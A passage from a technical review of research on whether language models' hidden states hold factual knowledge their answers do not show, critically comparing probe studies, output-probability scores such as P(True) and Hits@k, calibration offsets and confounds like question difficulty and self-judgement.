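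Such short lists are probably not common enough to explain the result. Luck alone could account for it only if nearly two thirds of the questions without a correct sample had lists as short as the Volvo question's. Gemma's accuracy suggests that its lists were usually longer. Greedy decoding was right on 22.7% of its questions and a single random sample on 11.3%, so even where the greedy answer was correct, at most half of the samples could have been correct on average. A model whose samples vary this much on questions it can answer is unlikely to produce only four different wrong answers on most of the questions it can't. Luck may well explain some of the 7.2%, but probably only a minor part. The calculation treats the gold answer like any other candidate, although it came from Wikidata and all the others came from the model.

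Gekhman and colleagues offer two hypotheses about the cause but did not test either. Both concern post-training, the additional training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Post-training may concentrate probability on a single answer, so that other previously plausible answers almost disappear from the samples, while the hidden states still carry information about whether they are correct. Or it may reward fluent style over accuracy. All three models in the study had been post-trained, so running the same measurements on their base versions would be a fairly direct test of the first hypothesis.

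### Choosing among a thousand answers

If the probe can recognise correct answers, it should be able to select one from many samples by picking the answer it scores highest. Gekhman and colleagues tried this with all 1,000 samples. In the table below, every column after the second gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. "Perfect selection" picks a correct answer whenever the samples contain one.

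| Model | Gap in $K$ | Greedy decoding | Probe selects | Probe selects, gold answer added | Perfect selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 14% | 22.1 | 25.4 | 34.5 | 44.2 |
| Mistral 7B | about 49% | 18.8 | 22.0 | 33.9 | 38.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57% | 22.7 | 23.7 | 27.6 | 49.8 |
| Average | 40% | 21.2 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 44.3 |

The probe improves on greedy decoding by 2.5 percentage points, which Gekhman and colleagues also express as a relative gain of 12%. Choosing the sample with the highest $P(a \mid q)$ is a better baseline, since it needs no access to hidden states. This method was right 22.3% of the time, so the probe's lead over it is 1.4 points, or about 24 questions per model. The comparison omits selection by P(True), which would have been the hardest baseline to beat.

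Gemma has the largest gap in $K$, but selecting answers with the probe raises its accuracy by only one point over greedy decoding, the smallest gain of any model. Llama, which has the smallest gap, gains 3.3 points. Adding the gold answer also helps Gemma least (3.9 points, against 9.1 for Llama and 11.9 for Mistral). These results can differ because $K$ counts every pair, while accuracy depends only on the top answer. Gemma's probe apparently moves correct answers far up the list without often moving them to the top. P(True) may also work poorly for Gemma, which would widen the gap in $K$ however good the probe was. Either way, a large gap in $K$ does not reliably indicate how many more questions a model could answer.

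Nobody can reach the 32.0% in actual use, because adding the gold answer to the list requires already knowing it. The figure measures how often the probe picks a correct answer when the list always contains one, and the probe still fails in 68% of cases. Nobody can reach the 44.3% in actual use either, because perfect selection also requires the answer key.

The samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, but the probe selected a correct answer for only 23.7%, so it passed over a correct answer in about a fifth of all questions. Gekhman and colleagues think that many of these correct samples could be guesses. An answer with a probability of 0.001 has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 1,000 samples, and a list of several hundred names will sometimes include the right spouse by accident. If so, the probe was not necessarily wrong to rank such answers low, since the hidden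 states may have contained no information that they were correct.

### Thirty samples and the types of error

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, had already used a probe to choose among sampled answers. They worked with base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They let the models answer in whole sentences, so they had to decide which tokens' hidden states to read. The probe worked best on the tokens that make up the answer itself, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. They used a second language model to locate these tokens.

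The probe's performance depended considerably on which token it used. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, a probe on the last token of Mistral Instruct's whole response separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.71, while a probe on the last token of the exact answer reached 0.85. The best score based on outputs, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens, reached 0.75. For Llama Instruct, the exact-answer probe reached 0.83 and the same output score reached 0.79. The probe's advantage is smaller for Llama than for Mistral, which fits the pattern in $K$.

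However, these AUCs are pooled across questions, so a probe can also raise its score by recognising easy questions. A probe that Orgad and colleagues placed on the last token of the question, before the model had written any answer, reached 0.76 for Mistral and 0.77 for Llama. A probe can therefore achieve most of the exact-answer probe's improvement over chance (0.5) without using an answer.

To classify the errors, they sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and grouped the questions by the pattern of answers. The categories cover 96% of Mistral Instruct's errors. They trained probes to predict the category from the hidden states of a single greedy answer. The last column gives the range of the probes' AUCs across the four models.

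| Category | Pattern in 30 samples | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to answer | declines in at least half | 0.85–0.88 |
| Consistently correct | right in at least half | 0.81–0.88 |
| Consistently incorrect | the same wrong answer in at least half | 0.59–0.67 |
| Two competing | a right and a wrong answer at least 5 times each, with counts at most 5 apart | 0.61–0.68 |
| Many answers | more than 10 different answers | 0.84–0.90 |

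The probes did well when the model gave many different answers or refused to answer, but much less well when it kept repeating one mistake. The repeated mistake matters most for hidden knowledge because it is so hard to detect from the outputs. Orgad and colleagues point out that 0.59 is still better than chance, but it is not much better, and the probe here predicts a pattern of behaviour rather than finding the right answer.

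The selection experiment is closer to the point. They scored all 30 answers with the exact-answer probe, kept the best one, and compared the result with greedy decoding, a random choice and a majority vote. The probe improved accuracy on all three tasks they tried: TriviaQA, a set of mathematics problems, and Winobias, which tests for gender stereotypes. On questions that Mistral Instruct usually got right, it made little difference. In some of the other categories the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points. These were questions with one dominant wrong answer and an occasional right one, questions with two competing answers, and questions with many answers. (The paper labels the last group E1, which by its own definition contains no correct answer to select. It presumably means E2, the group in which the right answer appears at least once.)

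Gains of 30 to 40 points are much larger than the 2.5 points in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, and much of the difference comes from how the categories are defined. When one wrong answer makes up most of the samples, a majority vote is always wrong, and greedy decoding usually is too. Even a random choice would score higher than the majority vote, because it would sometimes hit the correct answer. To estimate the effect on a model's overall accuracy, a gain measured only on questions that the usual methods get wrong has to be multiplied by the share of such questions. The probe clearly finds some correct answers that a majority vote misses, but the gap across all of TriviaQA is not 30 to 40 points.

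### A probe trained on one task and tested on another

If hidden states contained a general signal for truth, a probe trained on quiz questions should also detect errors in mathematics or in film reviews. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. They scored each test by the larger of AUC and $1 - \text{AUC}$, to allow for signals that are reversed from one dataset to the next. Most results were above 0.5, but this is weak evidence that the probes generalise, because the measure cannot fall below 0.5.

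Orgad and colleagues subtracted the AUC of the best output-based score from that of probes trained on one dataset and tested on another. The probes rarely had any advantage left. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that call for similar skills. Probes transferred to some extent between TriviaQA, HotpotQA and a set of questions about film roles, which all test recall of facts, and between several tests of common sense. The researchers conclude that the models have several separate signals for correctness instead of a universal one.

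*Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (2025) found similar limits with harder true-false statements. The study drew plausible false statements from tables and built further datasets from question collections, adapting these datasets to each of the two open models it tested. The earlier findings about truthfulness in hidden states held up only partly, and probes still had difficulty generalising to the datasets that the models had helped to generate.

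The 40% figure reflects what a linear probe can extract after training on the same four relations that appear in the test. It is not known how well the same probe would rank answers about other relations, such as birthplaces, and the limited transfer elsewhere gives some reason to doubt that it would do as well.

### Multiple-choice questions

In the multiple-choice experiments of Park and colleagues, the probe outscored the models by about 20 points on TruthfulQA but by very little on most tests of ordinary knowledge, which bear most directly on stored facts. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, its lead was 0.0 points over Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.2 over Llama 3.1 8B. On science and mathematics subjects from the MMLU exam collection, it led both models by 0.2 points. On biomedical questions, it scored 0.3 points below Qwen and the same as Llama. Its lead was larger on the humanities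 subjects of MMLU, at 2.6 points over Qwen and 3.4 over Llama.

The large gaps occurred on tests that depend on something besides stored facts. BBQ is a test of social bias in which about half the questions lack the information needed for an answer, so the correct choice for those is "undetermined". On the age questions, the probe beat Llama by 29.3 points. Across the age and religion questions, Llama chose "undetermined" only 13% to 27% of the time, while the probes chose it 38% to 51% of the time. Park and colleagues suspect that the model favors definite answers even when it has reason not to give one. A probe can correct for this tendency without any additional fact about the people in the question.

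Results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, show how much the question format can matter. Qwen picked the right option for 47.8% of the problems, and the probe did 2.5 points better. Without the options, Qwen answered 91.6% correctly, presumably because it could write out its working first. The hidden states just before the model picked an option evidently did not contain most of the solutions it could work out in text.

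Park and colleagues also investigated whether the probe's information could influence the answer. Let $z_{\text{know}}$ be the scores that their probe for the correct option assigns to the options, and $z_{\text{pred}}$ the scores from their probe for the model's own choice, whose weights are $W_{\text{pred}}$. Their method, KAPPA, replaces the hidden state $h$ with

$$h' = h + W_{\text{pred}}\left(W_{\text{pred}}^{\top} W_{\text{pred}}\right)^{-1}\left(z_{\text{know}} - z_{\text{pred}}\right)$$

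This is the smallest change to $h$ after which the probe for the model's choice gives the same scores as the probe for the correct option. The model's remaining layers then continue from $h'$. With a stronger version of this change applied at six layers, Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. Qwen improved less, from 58.8% to 64.1%. When Qwen answered TruthfulQA questions without options, a change at one layer raised its accuracy from 41.7% to 44.2%.

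The experiment shows that changes along these directions can alter the answer, which a probe alone cannot show. It is weaker evidence that the unmodified model had the right answer and failed to use it. KAPPA takes a probe trained on TruthfulQA's answer key and writes its output into the model, so it would produce some improvement even if the probe had only learned to recognise something correlated with the right option.

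The two probes also use different directions in the hidden state. In the later layers, the average angle between their directions approached 90 degrees, about the angle between random directions in a space this large. Across eight benchmarks, the probe and the model tended to disagree more often where the angle was larger. The rank correlation was 0.976 for Llama and 0.619 for Qwen, though with only eight benchmarks the Qwen result could be due to chance ($p = 0.106$).

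### Three gaps in different units

| Study | Candidate answers | What the probe has to beat | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gekhman and colleagues | distinct answers from 1,000 samples, plus the gold answer | the best of three external scores | 40% in $K$, relative |
| Orgad and colleagues | 30 samples | greedy decoding, random choice, majority vote | 30 to 40 points of accuracy in some error categories |
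| Park and colleagues | three or four printed options | the option the model chose | about 20 points of accuracy on TruthfulQA, near zero on most knowledge tests |

Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the first is a ratio of two shares of answer pairs, while the other two are differences in accuracy, one of them measured only on questions selected for the model's failures. Even for the same models and questions, Gekhman and colleagues' study yields four different figures: 40% when comparing $K$, 12% when comparing accuracy with greedy decoding in relative terms, 2.5 points when subtracting instead, and 10.8 points when the gold answer is added.

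The near-zero gaps on knowledge tests are compatible with the 40% result. In a multiple-choice test, the model sees the right answer and only has to recognise it, which is closer to P(True) than to generating an answer. The gap for Llama was already small under P(True). Most training text also covers school science far better than the spouses and record labels of obscure people, so the models may have few science facts that they hold but can't reliably retrieve. Still, the multiple-choice results count against any general claim that hidden states contain much more factual knowledge than a model can express. They suggest that the gap is largest for rare facts that the model has to produce without being shown the answer.

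### Larger models

Gekhman and colleagues did not measure the gap in models above 9 billion parameters because of the cost. They used the larger Qwen3-32B to check for leaked facts, but without P(True) or any other external score, so that check does not measure the gap for this model.

Park and colleagues cover a wider range of sizes, though only on TruthfulQA. The probe's lead was 22.2 points for Qwen3 4B and 14.2 points for Qwen3 14B, and their intervention still worked on Qwen3 32B. They describe the gap as somewhat narrower in larger models. It narrows partly because more accurate models have less room for improvement. Qwen3 4B answered 43.5% of the questions wrongly and Qwen3 14B 28.4%, so the probe's lead equals about half of each model's errors. For the other three models they tested, the proportion is between 45% and 52%.

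The proportion may be steady because all five models' answers omit a similar share of what their hidden states contain. But the models differ in size, developer and accuracy, and the steadiness could equally come from TruthfulQA, if its correct options share a feature that a probe can learn from any competent model's hidden states.

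## How much of this knowledge already shows in the output probabilities?

Training a probe requires labelled examples and access to the model's hidden states, while using output probabilities requires neither. If these probabilities already separate right answers from wrong ones, the knowledge is hardly hidden, even when the model's stated answer is wrong. P(True) captures most of what the probe recovers from Llama 3 8B, but there are other ways to detect knowledge that the stated answer doesn't show.

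### The right answer among the top five tokens

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, start from cases like the capital of Washington state. A model may answer "Seattle" and still give a high probability to "Olympia", the right answer. To count such cases, they rank all tokens by the model's score for the next position and check whether any of the top $k$ matches the right answer. If this happens for $N^k_{\text{correct}}$ of $N$ questions, then

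$$\text{Hits@}k = \frac{N^k_{\text{correct}}}{N}$$

Researchers report that Llama 3 8B ranked the correct answer first for 17.2% of questions from DBpedia, a database derived from Wikipedia (Hits@1), and among its top five candidates for 57.9% (Hits@5). They conclude that the model stores far more facts than its answers suggest.

The paper's appendix gives lower figures for $k = 5$. Tao and colleagues divide the DBpedia questions into three groups by the popularity of their subjects, and the figures are 48.3%, 42.4% and 36.9%, from most to least popular. These cannot average to 57.9%, so the two sets of figures are inconsistent unless they come from different set-ups. Even 36.9% is more than twice the Hits@1 of 17.2%.

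A bigger problem is that the rule for counting a match is too loose. A single token often contains only part of an answer, so Tao and colleagues accept any token that shares at least three consecutive characters with the correct answer. "Olymp" correctly matches "Olympia", but "the" and "and" also match "Netherlands", and "New" matches New York, New Delhi and New Zealand.

Some of the results are hard to believe as measurements of knowledge. Qwen2 1.5B answered only 1.2% of the questions about popular DBpedia subjects correctly, yet its Hits@100 was 75.3%. On questions about popular books, Llama 3 8B had a Hits@100 of 67.8%, compared with 44.2% for the larger Llama 3 70B. Tao and colleagues take results like these to mean that larger models don't necessarily remember more. Accidental string matches seem at least as likely an explanation, since a hundred tokens offer many chances for a match.

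### What lies behind "unsure"

The prompt in these experiments told the models to answer "unsure" if they didn't know, and it included an example about an invented country. More than half of Llama 3 8B's replies on DBpedia were uninformative, a category that includes "unsure", empty strings and repeated text. In some of these cases, the right answer or part of it was the second or third most probable token.

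Tao and colleagues then tested whether the models could have answered. They removed candidate tokens that began with "uns", had fewer than three characters or were common function words. They appended the most probable remaining token to the prompt and let the model continue. This is a stricter test than Hits@5, because the model has to produce a complete answer.

For Llama 3 8B, accuracy on popular subjects rose from 9.8% to 13.6%. More than half of its replies had been uninformative, so fewer than one in 13 of those became correct answers. The gain varied widely between models. Accuracy rose from 11.2% to 23.0% for Llama 3 70B, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% for Mistral 7B. Allowing models to say "unsure" can evidently suppress correct answers, but for Llama 3 8B the recovered 3.8 points are less than a tenth of the rise from Hits@1 to Hits@5. Tao and colleagues present the method as a tool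 for analysis, not for practical use, which would also require counting how many "unsure" replies it turned into wrong answers.

### Five guesses among twenty answers

Suppose a model knows only that the answer to a question is one of twenty record labels, all equally plausible. Its top answer will be right 5% of the time, and the right answer will be among its top five in

$$\frac{5}{20} = 25\%$$

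of cases. The rise from 5% to 25% requires no knowledge of which label is correct.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of how much guessing could contribute to the DBpedia result. Assume that Llama 3 8B knows the answer to 17.2% of the questions. For the other 82.8%, its first choice is wrong and the right answer is equally likely to be any of 19 others. Four more candidates then bring the total to

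$$17.2\% + 82.8\% \times \frac{4}{19} \approx 34.6\%$$

Guessing alone would double the score without reaching 57.9%, or even the 36.9% for the least popular subjects. But some answers are more common than others, so a model that puts the most common ones first would do better than four in 19. The loose matching rule adds further hits.

*Keep Guessing?* (Yona, Honovich and colleagues, 2024) measured how often guessing common answers finds the right one on EntityQuestions, the dataset from which Gekhman and colleagues took their questions. For each relation, the baseline lists the $k$ most frequent answers in the dataset's training portion, regardless of the specific question. The paper compared this list with $k$ random samples from Gemma 2 9B and from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger Google model, for values of $k$ up to 1,000. At large $k$, the list contained the right answer more often than the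 samples did. A few samples followed by the list did better than either alone.

Yona and colleagues explain that some relations are difficult for the models but have few possible answers. They add that a list has an advantage over samples because its entries are all different, while samples repeat. The top $k$ tokens in Hits@$k$ are all different too, so a list would have been a natural baseline for Tao and colleagues, but they did not include one. A list would help less with the relations that Gekhman and colleagues selected. Few people share a spouse, for example, so a list of common spouses would rarely contain the right answer.

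### A model that always answers YES

Yes-no questions avoid the problem of partial matches. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave models a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions did. The others differed from a valid conclusion by one edit, such as an added negation or two swapped names. The researchers preferred this design to free-form answers because visible features of a free-form answer can predict its correctness about as well as hidden states can.

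Qwen3 0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 questions, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a linear probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.964. The questions came from 30 logical structures, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure they had left out of its training.

They then looked at the difference between the model's own logits for the two answers,

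$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

This difference, $m$, needs no training, and it separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.887. Valid conclusions tended to have a larger $m$. The model still answered YES every time, because greedy decoding picks YES whenever $m$ is above zero, and $m$ was above zero for every conclusion, by 4.6 standard deviations on average.

If a valid conclusion has an $m$ of 3.4 and an invalid one has an $m$ of 2.6, the model ranks them correctly but answers YES to both. It would get both right if it answered YES only when $m$ reached a threshold $\tau$ of 2.93. Villuri and colleagues found a threshold of about this value when they fitted $\tau$ on 29 structures at a time and tested it on the thirtieth. Using the fitted threshold raised accuracy from 50.0% to 81.0%. Setting $\tau$ to the median of $m$ gave the same accuracy without labels, but it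 requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid.

Could a better threshold have done more? If $m$ follows two normal distributions with equal spread, one for valid and one for invalid conclusions, the best possible accuracy is

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUC of 0.887 allows about 80%, and an AUC of 0.964 about 90%. The measured accuracies were 81.0% with the fitted threshold and 89.8% with the probe. The correction therefore recovered practically everything that the order of the scores permits. The remaining nine points come from the probe's better ordering, and no choice of threshold would recover them.

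Four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect as the fitted threshold. The average of $m$ fell from 4.64 to 0.01 standard deviations above zero, and accuracy rose to 81.9%, while the AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). The examples apparently mostly removed the model's bias towards YES and did little to improve its judgement of the logic. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the offset grew, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

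The bias existed before post-training. The base version of Qwen3 0.6B had an offset of 2.6 standard deviations and answered YES almost every time.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may carry no information about what is correct. Comparing the AUC of $m$ with a probe's AUC shows which reason applies.

| Diagnosis | AUC of $m$ | AUC of the probe | What can improve the answers |
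|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | high | high | a new threshold, or examples that shift the scores |
| Concealed | about 0.5 | high | a method that uses hidden states |
| Absent | low | about as low | nothing, as far as a linear probe can tell |

On the logic task, Qwen3 0.6B is mainly miscalibrated, with a smaller concealed part that accounts for the probe's lead of 0.076.

A second task gave an example of missing knowledge. The prompt described an ant's moves on a grid and proposed a final position, and the model had to say whether the position was right. Each wrong position was the true endpoint of another path, so the position alone did not reveal the answer. Qwen3 0.6B again answered YES every time. On paths of four to six moves, the AUC was 0.538 for $m$ and 0.581 for the probe, so both barely separated right positions from wrong ones. On paths of two or three moves, the AUC was 0.587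 for $m$ and 0.704 for the probe.

The short paths don't fit neatly into any of the three diagnoses. The probe beats chance by 0.204 and $m$ by only 0.087, or 43% as much. On the logic task, $m$'s margin over chance is 83% of the probe's. So when this model had only partly worked out an answer, a much smaller share of the available information reached its outputs. That may also be true of half-remembered facts, although the model has to compute a short path on a grid rather than recall it.

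### Less for the probe to add in larger models

| | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a fitted threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of $m$ | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Lead of the probe | 0.076 | 0.010 | 0.008 |

The 8-billion-parameter model wrote worse answers than the 4-billion one. In 113 of its 1,200 replies it wrote neither YES nor NO, and Villuri and colleagues counted these replies as wrong. This, rather than the threshold, explains the larger model's worse result. Reading the logits directly avoids the problem.

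The probe's lead is about nine times smaller at 8 billion parameters than at 0.6 billion. Much of this is a ceiling effect, since an AUC of 0.980 leaves only 0.020 to gain. As a share of the possible gain, the lead falls much less steeply, from 67% to 48% and then to 40%. The lead at 8 billion parameters is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.019. The hidden states may still be useful for individual errors. A probe correctly judged 63.4% of the 82 conclusions that the 4-billion-parameter model got wrong.

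Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier research calls hidden knowledge is already present in the output logits. Their evidence is good for the logic task. They acknowledge that both tasks are synthetic and that natural questions with less certain labels might give different results. The prompt also contains everything needed to judge a conclusion, so the model doesn't have to recall any fact.

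### Offsets in factual questions

Factual tests show signs of similar offsets. Ye and colleagues asked OLMo 2 multiple-choice questions based on text from its training data, then asked it whether its answers were correct. The 7-billion-parameter version answered 75.5% of the academic questions correctly, but it was right about whether its answers were correct only 28.0% of the time. It would have been right 24.5% of the time if it had rejected every answer.

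On questions about events after the training period, the same model answered 33.9% correctly, and its verdicts on those answers were right 61.3% of the time. Marking every answer wrong would have been right 66.1% of the time. Both results fit a model that marks nearly all its answers wrong, which is the opposite of Qwen's bias.

The 32-billion-parameter version seems to lean the other way, toward accepting its answers. Its verdicts were right for 83.8% of the academic questions and 54.8% of the questions about later events. Accepting every answer would have been right for 83.0% and 43.6%. Ye and colleagues describe the drop from trained to unseen material as a collapse in the model's ability to judge itself. Much of the drop, however, occurs because the model answers fewer questions about later events correctly, so a habit of accepting its answers produces more wrong verdicts.

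Their headline result on rare facts is also hard to interpret as a gap. For subjects that appeared once in the training data, they report a probe score of 84% and correct answers to 54% of the questions. These are different kinds of number, so subtracting them doesn't give the share of facts that the model holds but fails to state.

The level of an output probability can be just as misleading. On the academic questions, accuracy rose with model size, from 75.5% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 79.8% for the 13-billion one and 83.0% for the 32-billion one. The length-normalised probability scores for the same models were 63.2, 29.7 and 57.1, so the score fell by more than half between the two smaller models even though accuracy improved.

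### Why an offset cannot explain the gap in $K$

$K$ depends only on the order of answers to the same question, so adding the same offset to the score of every candidate answer leaves it unchanged. This holds even if the offset differs between questions, though that could change a pooled AUC.

For example, in the table for the Volvo question, $z_A - z_B$ (the logit for "correct" minus the logit for "incorrect") is 4 lower for every candidate after the shift.

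| Candidate answer | Correct? | P(True) | $z_A - z_B$ | P(True) after the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.473 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.980 | 3.89 | 0.473 |
| BMW | no | 0.941 | 2.77 | 0.226 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.926 | 2.53 | 0.186 |
| BMW engines | no | 0.245 | −1.13 | 0.006 |
| Stellantis | no | about 0 | very low | about 0 |

Before the shift, Gemma would accept four of the six candidates. Afterwards it would reject all six, including both correct ones, much as Qwen accepted every conclusion. But $K$ is 5/8 both before and after the shift. Raising it to the probe's value of 1 would require ranking "Volvo Buses" above "BMW Group" and "Volvo" above both "BMW" and "BMW Group", and changing the threshold does not change the ranking.

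The threshold account therefore does not by itself explain the 40% gap that Gekhman and colleagues measured. The explanation must involve something that affects some candidates more than others. Answer length affects $P(a \mid q)$ in this way, and the familiarity of a name such as BMW may too. A researcher could try to estimate such a bias by scoring the same names under unrelated questions and subtracting those scores. This might not work. When Villuri and colleagues estimated their much simpler offset from prompts with placeholder text, accuracy rose only to 55.9%.

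The answer labels may also be a cause. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, and 30 with arbitrary letters, where "B" meant that the conclusion followed and "A" that it didn't. In one of these 30, the AUC of $m$ for Qwen3 4B was 0.03, so the model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly in reverse. A reversed order would lower $K$, and changing the threshold cannot correct it.

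Gekhman and colleagues' prompt for P(True) also uses letters, although with "A" for correct, which is probably the easier assignment. The stable rankings across the 90 combinations are therefore weaker support for their single wording than they appear. A general reversal is unlikely, since P(True) was their best external score in all twelve combinations of model and relation. But if Gemma sometimes confused the letters, its P(True) would rank answers less well than the model could, and part of its 57% gap would come from the prompt. Repeating the measurement with "yes" and "no" instead of letters would test this without changing the probe.

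## Does the probe read the fact or something that accompanies it?

Gekhman and colleagues found that their probe ranks answers better than any score they computed from the outputs, and a misplaced threshold doesn't explain the difference. It is still unclear what the probe responds to, because logistic regression uses whatever separates the correct training examples from the wrong ones. Correct answers may also be tidier, come from easier questions, contain more familiar names, or be the answers the model would accept if asked. A probe that picked up one of these properties could appear to read the fact.

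### Visible features of the answer

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri and colleagues also asked models to write logical conclusions instead of judging supplied ones. They trained one classifier on the writing model's hidden states and another on ten visible features of the answer, covering its length, format and completeness. Two other language models graded the answers and agreed with each other in at least 99% of cases.

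For the 4-billion-parameter model, the ten features predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for the hidden states. Under more lenient grading, the AUCs were 0.970 and 0.837. Combining the features with the hidden states gave no improvement. The models mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so those answers were visibly wrong.

Crude grading can make a probe look better than it is. When Villuri and colleagues graded answers by keyword overlap, prediction from the hidden states scored 0.856 and prediction from the ten visible features scored 0.870. A keyword grade depends partly on how the answer looks, so a probe can predict it from those same features. Careful grading cut the share of answers counted as correct from 15.7% to 5.5%.

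This objection is weaker against Inside-Out, where the answers are short names and a separate model compares each one with the gold answer. Classifiers that received only word counts or averaged word vectors did no better than guessing, but those inputs carry little information about whether an unfamiliar name occurs in both the question and the answer. In the Volvo question, both correct answers contain "Volvo" and none of the wrong ones do. A rule that ranked answers higher if they shared a word with the question would order all eight pairs correctly, just as the probe does. Spouses often share a surname, so the same rule might work for some of those questions. It would presumably be less useful for authors and record labels, where the probe also beat the external scores. Measuring $K$ for a few such rules would take little compute.

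Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, address a different worry, that the probe learns the task by itself and owes little to the model. Their control task gives every word a random label and keeps that label fixed wherever the word occurs. The hidden states cannot contain labels that the researchers have just invented, so a probe can only succeed by memorising them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

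$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe on a modern model can easily memorise its training labels. Each hidden state of Llama 3 8B has 4,096 numbers, and the Inside-Out probe had about 4,000 training examples. A linear probe with at least as many weights as examples can generally fit any labels, so its accuracy on the training examples isn't evidence that it reads the fact. But Gekhman and colleagues tested the probe only on new facts, where memorised labels don't help.

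A control task would not reveal that a probe reads the familiarity of a name instead of the fact. The hidden states may well encode familiarity, which is unrelated to the random labels, so the probe would still have high selectivity. Each property that accompanies the fact needs its own experiment.

### The difficulty of the question

Some questions are hard for every model. A probe that detects them can predict errors without any information about what the model being probed has stored.

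In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues measured how much such a probe gains from reading the model's own hidden states. They ran each question through Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and recorded the hidden states at the question's last token, before any answer. To predict whether Gemma, for example, would answer correctly, they trained one probe on Gemma's hidden states and others on those of Llama, Qwen or a model built to represent text as vectors. If Gemma's hidden states contain information about what Gemma knows that the other models' hidden states lack, the first probe should be more accurate than the others.

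On complete test sets, a probe trained on a model's own hidden states rarely predicted that model's correctness better than a probe trained on another model's hidden states. In a comparison that also included the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's own probe beat the best outside probe by 0.017 to 0.021 in AUC on three sets of factual questions. For Llama and Qwen 2.5, the difference was between −0.012 and 0.002. Gemma's hidden states were usually also the best for predicting the other models' correctness, so its small lead may only mean that those states represent questions well.

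On average, any two of the three models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions. A sign in Llama's hidden states that Llama will answer correctly therefore usually predicts that Gemma will too. Ashuach and colleagues removed this overlap by testing the probes only on questions where one of the two models was right and the other wrong. They did not retrain the probes on these questions, because a probe could have exploited the fact that one model's success there always means the other's failure.

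On these questions, each model's own probe won on all three factual datasets. The researchers put the advantage at about 5%, which is not a difference in accuracy but the share of the remaining room for improvement:

$$\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{own}} - \text{AUC}_{\text{other}}}{1 - \text{AUC}_{\text{other}}}$$

In the comparison with Qwen3-32B, the differences in AUC for the three smaller models were only 0.015 to 0.034. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the difference of 0.034 was 6.8% of the gap between the best outside probe's AUC and a perfect score of 1, which implies an AUC of about 0.50 for that probe and 0.53 for Gemma's own. The same calculation for Llama gives 0.49 and 0.50, so its own probe scored higher than the outside probe but not noticeably better than chance. These figures are averages over layers, and at the best layer Gemma's own probe had an AUC of about 0.56.

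The test also puts outside probes at a disadvantage. If Llama's hidden states show that Llama will succeed, an outside probe will tend to predict that Gemma will succeed too, and on these questions that prediction is always wrong. This can happen only if Llama's hidden states contain something specific to Llama, so it is evidence of private information. But it makes this information look more useful than it is for ordinary questions.

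For mathematics, there was no advantage even where the models differed. A plausible reason is that the difficulty of a calculation lies mostly in the problem, whereas recalling a fact depends on what a particular model retained from training. This fits the results by layer, where the advantage on factual questions was near zero in the early layers and became reliable from about layer 10 to 15 onwards.

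Much of the shared signal comes from the names in the question. New probes, trained on the hidden states the model produced when given only each question's names and nouns, kept about three quarters of the original probes' margin over chance on TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and just over half on a third set, Mintaka. A probe can apparently learn a good deal from whether the people and places appeared in the model's training data.

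Question difficulty cannot explain the Inside-Out result, because $K$ only compares answers to the same question. The method of Ashuach and colleagues could still be useful. If a probe on Llama's hidden states ordered Gemma's candidate answers as well as Gemma's own probe does, the ordering would depend on something both models share. That could be the fact itself or a general sense of which answers are plausible.

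### The model's own opinion

When asked to check its own answers, a model often accepts the right ones and rejects the wrong ones. A probe trained to separate right answers from wrong ones may therefore learn to predict the model's verdict instead of correctness. In *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, Lu (2026) separates the two by collecting answers that the model misjudges.

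| | Model accepts the answer | Model rejects the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Answer is right** | A | B |
| **Answer is wrong** | C | D |

Lu illustrates cell C with the question "What is 14 × 14?" The model answers 197 instead of 196. When asked whether it believes this answer is correct, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.86. A probe that reads correctness should score such an answer below the right answers in cell B, which the model rejects, while a probe that reads the model's opinion should score it above them. Both kinds of probe would score cell A above cell D, so those two cells can't distinguish them.

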